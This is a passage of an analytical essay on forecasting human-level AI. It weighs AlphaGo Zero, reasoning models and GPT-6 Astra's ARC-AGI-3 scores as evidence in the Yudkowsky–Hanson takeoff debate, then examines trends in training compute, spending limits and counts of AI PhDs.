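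Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. But he added that Go had still taken humans centuries to learn. He argued that if Hanson's supporters now wanted to say the real world is different, because it contains facts that even a very fast AI would be slow to learn, they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

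Yudkowsky also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and would have lost a bet on how fast it improved. This doesn't defeat his argument. If his view gave such rapid progress a probability of 0.1 and Hanson's gave it 0.05, both men should have been surprised, but the likelihood ratio would still be 2 in Yudkowsky's favour.

### One more tool, or a fourth data point

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one AI system could gain on the rest of the world, over a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. Computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Computers sort lists better than any human, and linear regression, a standard way to fit a line to data, makes better predictions than people on many problems. Together, these tools have not come close to human-level AI. Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool.

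He also argued that most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and that the hard part is managing the complexity. Finding one more good tool is therefore weak evidence that the complexity will go away. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of broad, capable systems, and the human brain is arguably the only such system available. He granted that both views are hard to disprove.

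In the discussion that followed, Hanson compared the result to a large terrorist attack. An attack is technically evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every day without one is evidence of the opposite, and over recent history as a whole the two may cancel out. He thought the discovery of big new tools might work the same way. The same arithmetic lowers Nadia's estimate to 23% in a year with no result.

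Several readers thought he was giving the evidence too little weight. One said that earlier game programs had used a complicated mixture of parts to capture a game's structure, and that DeepMind had removed those parts and got a stronger program. Another, who found Hanson's model more convincing than Yudkowsky's, said that a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would move him towards Yudkowsky's, but that AlphaGo Zero was only one data point. Someone else replied that it was more like the third or fourth, because the same kind of neural network had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games.

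If each of four results has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, their combined ratio is 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, which raises a 30% prior to 39%. So the readers and Hanson could agree that each result is weak evidence and still reach different forecasts. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the four results are independent, and four successes of one technique probably aren't.

### The missing premise about dates

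Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about takeoff and about whether intelligence comes from a few good designs or a great mass of detail, not about when human-level AI would arrive. During the original debate, Yudkowsky expected foom but told Hanson that neither of them knew in which decade it would come. In his reply, Hanson did say that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates, but he based this on average progress across many fields, which AlphaGo Zero barely affects.

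To get from their argument to a timeline, a forecaster needs a further premise, such as that researchers will reach human-level AI sooner if it needs only a simple design. This is plausible but far from certain, because a simple idea can take a very long time to find, and companies can build a complicated system quickly if enough of them work on its parts.

Strong evidence about AI design can have only a small effect on a timeline forecast. Suppose Nadia thinks human-level AI is equally likely to need a simple design or a complicated one. She gives early arrival a 40% chance if the design is simple and 20% if it is complicated, so her overall probability is 30%. She then takes AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a simple design, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises her probability of a simple design from 50% to 60%. Her probability of early arrival becomes 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20%, or 32%.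 A fairly strong update about design has raised her probability of early arrival by two percentage points, the same as direct evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

To justify a ratio of 1.67, she would have to believe that simplicity affects the date far more, or that AlphaGo Zero is evidence about dates for some other reason. The most obvious other reason is that the same method might work on the rest of what people do.

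### What Go gave the program for free

AlphaGo Zero's method relied heavily on Go's exact rules, which gave the program a perfect simulator. Someone developing a drug can't run millions of trials in three days, and simulated patients may not respond as real ones would.

Go also has a clear winner, so nobody has to judge how good the play was. A teacher or a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, or may never learn. And the Go program can always play against a copy of itself, which is an opponent of exactly the right strength.

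One reader of Hanson's reply, when asked how general AlphaGo Zero's method was, said it needed the full state of the game as input and a small list of separate actions to choose from. Another replied that life is not even approximately a game of that kind. If so, success at Go was fairly likely whether human-level AI was twenty years away or a hundred, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. As researchers removed those conditions, it became clearer how much the method depended on them.

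### How far the recipe travelled

Within months of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's AlphaZero was playing chess and shogi at a superhuman level. That showed the method didn't depend on anything specific to Go, but chess and shogi also have exact rules, perfect simulators and clear winners, so they tested very little of what a forecaster cares about.

MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, didn't have to start with exact rules, because its search looked ahead using a model of the game that it had learned from playing. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set records on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. It still needed a score and a game that it could play an enormous number of times.

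More complicated games gave mixed results. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that revisited the debate after GPT-4 came out, notes that DeepMind first trained its program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see the whole map, on records of human games. The essay says the same of OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team game, but this seems to be wrong, as OpenAI trained it by self-play from random settings. OpenAI's engineers did design rewards by hand for useful intermediate steps, so their method wasn't quite the same as AlphaGo Zero's either.

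Language models then gained much broader abilities in a different way, by learning to predict text that people have written. Developers train them on a large share of all the text available. According to the same essay, the technical report on Google's PaLM 2 lists 18 authors for work on the training data, more than for the architecture. The systems closest to general intelligence relied mainly on human knowledge, so anyone who had concluded from AlphaGo Zero that AI would soon do without it would have made a bad forecast of the next five years. But someone who had concluded that a simple network could achieve a lot would have done well, since the core of a model like GPT-3 is one large network of a standard type.

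Part of AlphaGo Zero's method reappeared in language models in 2024. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known language model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI trained this skill by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a system for good results. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the approach more openly with R1-Zero. It gave a language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers without showing it worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

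R1-Zero's training loop is recognisably AlphaGo Zero's, with an answer checker in place of the rules of Go. The big difference is that R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics written by people, while AlphaGo Zero started from random weights.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, describes the limits of such training. According to the paper, reasoning models can automate work in a field when the underlying model knows enough about the field and something can check exactly whether an answer is right. Programming and much of mathematics meet both conditions. The paper adds that collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so companies will do it first where it is profitable. If that is right, the method's spread depends on investment in each field, and a forecaster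 should expect it to take longer than AlphaGo Zero's three days of self-play.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AI will again come to rely less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from that data in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. Imitation can make a system competent at many things, but it can't by itself produce knowledge that no human has. They expect future systems to act over months or years and learn from signals in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate when the goal is fitness or an exam result when the goal is learning a language.

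Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so a computer can verify every step. It started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024 it was part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The example supports a narrower claim than the one Silver and Sutton make. A formal proof checker is as exact as the rules of Go, while heart rates and exam results are slow, noisy and easy to game. Silver and Sutton suggest letting people give feedback that adjusts which signals the system pursues. That might work, but it makes the system depend on human judgement again, and nobody can repeat that process millions of times in a few days.

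Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning has been adding less than it seems to. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared language models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts, up to hundreds, the original models caught up and often solved more of the problems. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Training that raises the 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already find the solution. AlphaGo Zero is a clear contrast, because a randomly initialised network would practically never play a superhuman game by chance.

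Yue and colleagues tested models trained with modest amounts of reinforcement learning by later standards, so their finding may not hold for the largest recent systems. OpenAI now says its model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and it is hard to see how the model could have picked that proof from answers it had absorbed from human text. Others can also check the proof. A forecaster should probably give Silver and Sutton a good deal of credit for checkable work and much less, so far, for everything else.

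### How the two sets of predictions turned out

By the time of GPT-4, some of Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions could be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* took a single collection of their debates and essays from 2008 to 2013 and picked out the predictions on which strong evidence had since come in. It then compared how much events would have surprised a reader who believed Hanson and one who believed Yudkowsky, which is an informal likelihood ratio with no numbers assigned.

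| Question | Whose view fared better |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
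| Can a good design do without human knowledge? | Too unclear to call |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Depends on the reading |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, and computing power is a major reason. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but the field made most of its later gains with vastly more hardware.

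On how much AI depends on human knowledge, the essay counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for Yudkowsky's view and language models as evidence for Hanson's, and says that which view is favored overall depends on which kind of system matters more for general intelligence. As of 2026, language models seem to matter more, which favors Hanson, although the strongest ones also rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

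Readers disputed several rows. One would have given Yudkowsky the point on sharing, because companies mostly retrain their models from scratch and discard the old ones. Another would have given Hanson the human-knowledge question outright, and gave Yudkowsky clear credit for short timelines and very general designs. A third argued that a man who admired Cyc in 2008 can't have expected a simple network with a lot of hardware to work at all. These objections are reasonable and could shift the scores by a point or two either way. They also show how hard it is to score predictions that have no date or probability.

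Yudkowsky's verdict on himself was much more favourable. In a later exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, he said that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", meaning that it had gone further in his direction than his own position had. His example was GPT-3, which he said had a simpler design and generalised to more kinds of task than he had told Hanson to expect. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes a search of the debate that found no clear statement of that prediction. The closest match was a claim that human-level AI would be able to work across many fields, which doesn't imply a simple design.

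He also now finds it easier to imagine AI reaching human level and somewhat beyond without improving itself, because simple systems got much better just from more computing power. This weakens part of his original case, since he now thinks it more plausible that the world could spend a while with such AI before any foom. A forecaster can accept this and bring the arrival date closer while expecting a slower takeoff.

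### The same steps for GPT-6 Astra

A result in September 2026 invited the same kind of reaction as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The best model in March had scored 0.5%.

The test consists of small video games that the player has never seen, shown as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal as well as the rules. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished at first sight. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the score for a level, leaving aside a cap for very efficient play, as

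(human baseline actions / AI's actions)²

so an AI that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the opening level is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the opening level of every such game, at human efficiency, would score 6.7%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the best model in March with its 0.5%, could hardly play at all.

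The scores stayed at that level for a while. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% by July.

A forecaster has to decide which of Astra's scores to use before interpreting the result. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At maximum reasoning effort, the adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. The 99.9% score came at a lower setting, and the adapter run scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off.

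Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that these figures come from different harnesses and that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. The fair comparison over time is between September's 62.7% and either Sol's 7.8% or March's 0.5%.

Even that comparison probably exaggerates how much the models improved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of its earlier moves. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an effect in the same direction. Some of the models that scored near zero may have been forgetting what they had worked out, so their scores can't be treated as a pure measure of ability.

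It is easier to tell whether this result came early than it was for AlphaGo Zero, because the designers had recorded what they expected. They thought action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, and that a model able to finish the games might still need far more exploration than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its guess was wrong and calls the result a step change.

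The conditions were less favourable than in Go, because Astra had no rules to read and couldn't practise a private game millions of times before its score counted. But the games are deterministic, their goals are fixed, and a player has only a few possible actions besides clicking on a cell. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity or open-endedness of the real world. It also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as AI that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

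A bigger worry is that a model may have been trained for the test. The paper that introduced the test explains how a company could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, and argues that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the puzzles' colours without being given it. ARC Prize reduces that risk by keeping the scored games private and making them different from the 25 public ones, but it doesn't say in its account of Astra whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

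A forecaster can include that uncertainty in the likelihood ratio. Suppose that in March they gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. Suppose also that, without special preparation, the probability of a score above 60% on the standard harness by September was 0.3 if human-level AI arrives by 2035 and 0.2 if it doesn't. The ratio is 1.5, so such a score raises the forecast from 30% to 39%. Now suppose there is an even chance that OpenAI trained the model on similar games, and that with such training the probability of that score was 0.8 in either case. The average probabilities are 0.55 and 0.5, so the ratio falls to 1.1 and the score raises the forecast only to 32%. This forecaster would learn more from finding out how OpenAI trained the model than from a more precise score.

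Cost matters too if the target is the surveys' high-level machine intelligence, which has to be cheaper than people as well as better. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. If that covers one pass through the 55 games in the set, it comes to about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players around $13 a game plus $5 for each one they finished. This is a weak reason to expect a long delay, because prices for a given level of AI performance have tended to fall quickly, as they did in Go. But it does justify forecasting separately when AI will be able to do a task and when it will do it more cheaply than people.

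Someone who already moved their date in July because of Sol's 7.8% should also count only the part of Astra's score that still surprised them. That part may be small if they expected scores to keep rising. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, which may have no fixed goal. A forecaster can write down today how likely early success on such a test would be under each hypothesis.

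## Reading the trend in training compute

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, a short analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of how much computing power researchers had used to train well-known AI systems. Training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Readers disagreed about whether this meant human-level AI was closer or further away than they had thought.

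### Two ways to count AlexNet's operations

Researchers rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, so OpenAI had to estimate it. Where a paper described the network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. For AlexNet the sum was

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP

The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 is there because training runs the network forwards on each image and then works backwards through it to find how each internal number should change, which takes about twice as much work again. (These rounded inputs actually multiply to 4.9 × 10^17, a difference too small to matter here.)

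The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet's authors wrote that they had trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so OpenAI assumed they ran at a third of that speed:

2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10^12 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

The two answers are within 10% of each other. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a chart that covers a factor of 300,000.

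OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet used about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a 2018 guest post for AI Impacts, Ryan Carey puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 320,000 times as much. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings, and the two systems were 61 months apart, so compute doubled about every 3.4 months. OpenAI's trend covered 15 systems, but the two endpoints alone give the same doubling time.

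OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the chart shows the trend among compute-intensive projects. In an appendix, it listed important work that had needed very little, including *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero appeared four months later and used about 20,000 times as much. Someone looking only at the top of the chart would have missed the transformer, which mattered more over the next decade.

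### Closer to human-level AI, or closer to the end of the money

The case for shorter timelines compared this trend with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, compute would have grown about sixfold in those 61 months. The slower pace had been enough to produce personal computers and mobile phones, so growth seven times faster seemed likely to bring major advances. OpenAI was more careful. It thought nobody should be confident that the trend would stop soon, since the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware and the largest training runs used only a few million dollars' worth. It also said that past trends can't show how long this one will last.

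OpenAI also reported that the growth came mostly from researchers paying to use more chips at once, and less from better chips. To work out how long that could continue, Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. The computing used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, companies could keep up with the trend for only 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could afford perhaps $200 billion, about 1% of the country's annual output, and could keep up for five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend this to ten years.

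Carey makes a small error in his footnotes, treating the 0.97 years that a tenfold rise in compute takes as 0.97 tenfold rises a year. With the correct formula, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and all his limits arrive a few months earlier, which doesn't change his conclusion.

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more pessimistic. He argued that if the AI progress people had seen by 2018 had taken 300,000 times more compute, then compute produced less progress than they had assumed, and the rapid increases in compute were about to end.

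### Milestones from brains and from Go

Carey also compared the compute people could afford with three amounts that might be enough for human-level AI.

The first was the amount of computation a brain does during a human childhood. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the speed a computer would need to simulate a brain, and the median was 10^18 operations per second. Eighteen years at that speed comes to 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI's trend continued, the largest training run would reach that total in about three and a half years.

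Carey based the second amount of compute on AlphaGo Zero, because AI systems learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to overtake AlphaGo Lee. A person playing one game an hour without stopping would need 285 years to play that many, and simulating a brain for that long takes about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. The trend would reach this amount 14 months after the childhood milestone. The last amount, enough to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution, was out of reach for decades at any plausible level of spending.

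He guessed that human-level AI might arrive before or after the Go milestone. General intelligence probably takes more examples to learn than Go does, which would make the milestone too low. But AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, and the original AlphaGo had needed only about a tenth as many examples. A simulated brain may also waste a lot of computation on biological detail. Either of these would make the milestone too high.

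A bigger problem is that estimates of the brain's compute are too uncertain to narrow a timeline much. They range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, depending on how much of the brain's chemistry the simulation includes. At the low end, AlphaGo Zero had already used more compute than a brain uses during childhood. At the high end, developers would run out of money for larger training runs before reaching that amount.

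In an online reply to Carey and Garfinkel, one commenter argued that only the lower estimates matter, because forecasters care about the useful work a brain does, not its physical details. At the inventor Ray Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 operations per second, each of the first two milestones becomes a hundred times easier to reach. The commenter expected a project to use as much compute as a human childhood within five years, even if growth slowed, after which human-level AI would depend on better algorithms.

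The writer also rejected Garfinkel's inference, arguing that nobody can measure precisely how capable AI is, so the programs of 2018 might have been more capable than they looked. AlphaZero had about as many neurons as a blackbird has in its cortex, which seemed a promising sign. Another reader answered that blackbirds are vastly more impressive than AlphaZero, so the algorithms must need a lot of work.

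### Three years with less than one doubling

The trend ended around the time OpenAI described it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

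Carey had called his limits upper bounds, and growth stopped long before it reached them. Lyzhov estimated that a run on OpenAI's line in 2021 would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. The largest technology companies could have paid that, but none did. (Lyzhov's figure depends heavily on where the line starts. Extending it from AlphaGo Zero itself gives about 3,500 times GPT-3's compute.)

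The discussion under Lyzhov's post shows how uncertain a single point on such a chart can be. An earlier calculation for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had given 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have put it roughly on the trend. Lyzhov read DeepMind's description of the training differently and got 2 × 10^23. A reader then pointed out that he had confused chips with the boards that hold them, and that the right figure was 6 × 10^22. The first and last estimates differ by a factor of 40, so misreading one sentence could have changed whether the trend appeared to have continued or ended.

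### What two Go programs do to a fitted line

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected a much larger set of 123 systems. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also saw a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. They acknowledged that they had picked this group by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold to match.

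Another dataset, restricted to the years OpenAI studied, gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for that period, and the mistake was to assume that the trend would continue over the next few years.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero accounted for much of the steepness of the trend line in OpenAI's chart. Master used about 22 times as much compute as anything before it, and Zero roughly doubled that. A point far above the others makes a fitted line steeper if it falls near the end of the period and flatter if it falls near the start. For example, if each year's largest training run grows steadily for five years, the line might show compute doubling every 7.2 months. Making the final year's run ten times larger shortens the fitted doubling time to 5.2 months, while making the first year's run ten times larger lengthens it to 12 months. The two Go programs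 were near the end of OpenAI's chart, so they made growth look faster, but in a chart of 2016 to 2022 they come early and make it look slower.

Sevilla and colleagues tested this on record-setters, the systems that used more compute than any before them. For 2016 to 2022, the records doubled every 8.5 months with the two programs included and every 7.5 months without them. (The 8.5 months is from their table; their text says about a year.) Excluding the programs improved the fit far more than it changed the slope. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, rose from 0.66 to 0.93. With the programs included, the 95% range for the doubling time was 2.3 to 19.3 months, which is compatible with almost any account of AI progress. Without them, the range for the slope implies a doubling time of roughly 6 to 12 months. In the fit to all models, excluding the two programs removes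 a lot of noise but leaves the median slope unchanged.

Removing them also raised the number of record-setters from seven to nine, since some later models had missed the record only because AlphaGo Zero used so much compute. One extreme system therefore adds a misleading point to the trend and also keeps useful points out of it.

A forecaster who fits a line to record-setting systems should refit it without the one or two most extreme systems, and then with different first and last years. If the slope or its range changes a lot, the line is too unreliable to extend far. It also helps to ask why a record was so high. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost range from Carey's $10 million to $35 million, against about $4.6 million for GPT-3, so DeepMind seems to have been unusually willing to pay for Go. That willingness can produce a one-time jump in spending, but it can't grow tenfold every year.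 There is still a case for tracking the records, since the most expensive systems are the most likely to do something new.

### From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4

OpenAI's trend line has training compute doubling every 3.4 months. Extended from AlphaGo Zero, at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017, it reaches about 3 × 10^31 FLOP in July 2025, after 93 months and a little over 27 doublings. The largest known training run by then was for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of more than 60,000.

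Compute had in fact grown about 2,500-fold, or 11.3 doublings, which is one every eight months. This figure has the outlier problem too, because AlphaGo Zero is now the starting point and the average includes the flat years after it. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to the same end point, compute doubled every six months or slightly less.

These differences can shift a timeline by years. If human-level AI needs 10^30 FLOP, OpenAI's trend line would have reached that in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for the leading language models at five times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Starting from Grok 4, that rate reaches 10^30 FLOP in the spring of 2030, while doubling every eight months reaches it around the start of 2033.

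### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The most capable model is not always the one with the most training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

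The explanation is post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, and a model trained this way could match an older one while using about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

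OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and made an even better model. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the post-training data and the spare compute for the necessary experiments, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Including experiments, the whole project probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 did.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals. Over those years, a trend line fitted to the record-setting runs would have overstated the compute used to train the best models.

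The definition of training compute has become less clear. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a small one, and it isn't obvious whether the small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the large one.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. Developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up most of the total, and after that they could only add more by making the whole run bigger. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

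### Late 2026 and the next limits

That prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates the run's total compute at almost 10^27 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

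OpenAI's old hardware method offers a rough check. If 100,000 GPUs each had a top speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and ran at a third of it, they would need about 140 days to perform 10^27 operations, a plausible length for a training run. But OpenAI has published neither the length of the run nor the operation count, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

If it is right, Astra used at most twice as much compute as Grok 4 did 14 months earlier. Fivefold annual growth would have given more than six times as much. Growth may be slowing, but Grok 4 may also have been unusually large, or another company may have trained a larger model without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its compute. Two record-setting models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

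OpenAI has also released a measure of how well each of its models predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that, apart from GPT-4.5, the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began improving again with GPT-5.3. This fits Epoch AI's account of a pause in pretraining. However, the measure does not cover post-training, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

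GPT-4 passed the childhood milestone at Kurzweil's brain speed in 2023, as predicted in the reply to Carey. Astra has now passed Carey's median version of that milestone, about five years later than OpenAI's trend implied. His Go milestone is still about nine times larger than Astra's estimated total training compute. Carey assumed throughout that the AI would learn as efficiently as a person, and passing a compute milestone doesn't show that any system learns that efficiently.

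The limits on spending that Carey wrote about are also closer. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That covers much more than training, but it is half of what Carey thought a company could ever spend on one experiment.

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Training compute has grown faster, at 5-fold a year, partly because developers also run their chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has increased 1.4-fold a year, which means the computing power in use at any moment has grown about 3.6-fold a year. It also argues that runs of more than about nine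 months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Growth in training compute would then slow to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster.

The leading laboratories can do that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects that once they hold most of the chips, growth in their compute will depend on total chip production. Companies are already investing almost a trillion dollars a year in AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate from Astra's level, training compute would reach 10^30 FLOP in early 2034, about three years later than at fivefold growth.

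## Counting ML PhDs and other researchers

AI researchers are hard to count, but their number has grown much more slowly than training compute. The resource story in *A Sketch of Good Communication* starts from the number of machine-learning PhDs awarded each year. Forecasters use this number to estimate research effort, the amount of skilled work that goes into finding better methods. PhDs are a convenient substitute because universities record them every year and a doctorate trains people to do research.

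### How many AI PhDs there are

Most published figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* and its earlier editions, which cover computing departments in the United States and Canada. For the academic year 2024–25, 109 departments and schools reported 2,198 doctorates, including 1,909 in computer science. AI and machine learning was the largest specialty. Inside Higher Ed put its share at 28% based on an earlier edition of the survey, and applying that share to the 2024–25 total gives about 615 doctorates.

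Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics, draws on the same survey but gives only 442 new AI PhDs for 2024. That total counts graduates who went into industry (288), academia (145) or government (9), so it seems to leave out anyone whose next job the department didn't know. Departments didn't know the next job of 28% of all computing PhD graduates from American universities in 2025. If the share was similar for AI, the total would be a little over 600, which agrees with the first estimate. Some departments also don't answer the survey. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the average response rate among American institutions at 73%, so the full number could be above 800.

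Stanford HAI also gives a far larger figure of 6,030 American PhDs in "AI software-related" subjects in 2024, based on a White House list of majors that includes computer programming and applied mathematics. The federal classification of degrees has a separate code for AI, but very few universities use it. A forecaster who compared an old figure from the narrow count with a new one from the broad count would mistake the difference in definitions for a huge expansion.

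The trend within one definition is more useful. The narrow count rose from 178 in 2017 to 442 in 2024, doubling about every five years, while the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every eight months. Neither count includes China, where DeepSeek and several other leading developers are based.

### Conference authors and laboratory staff

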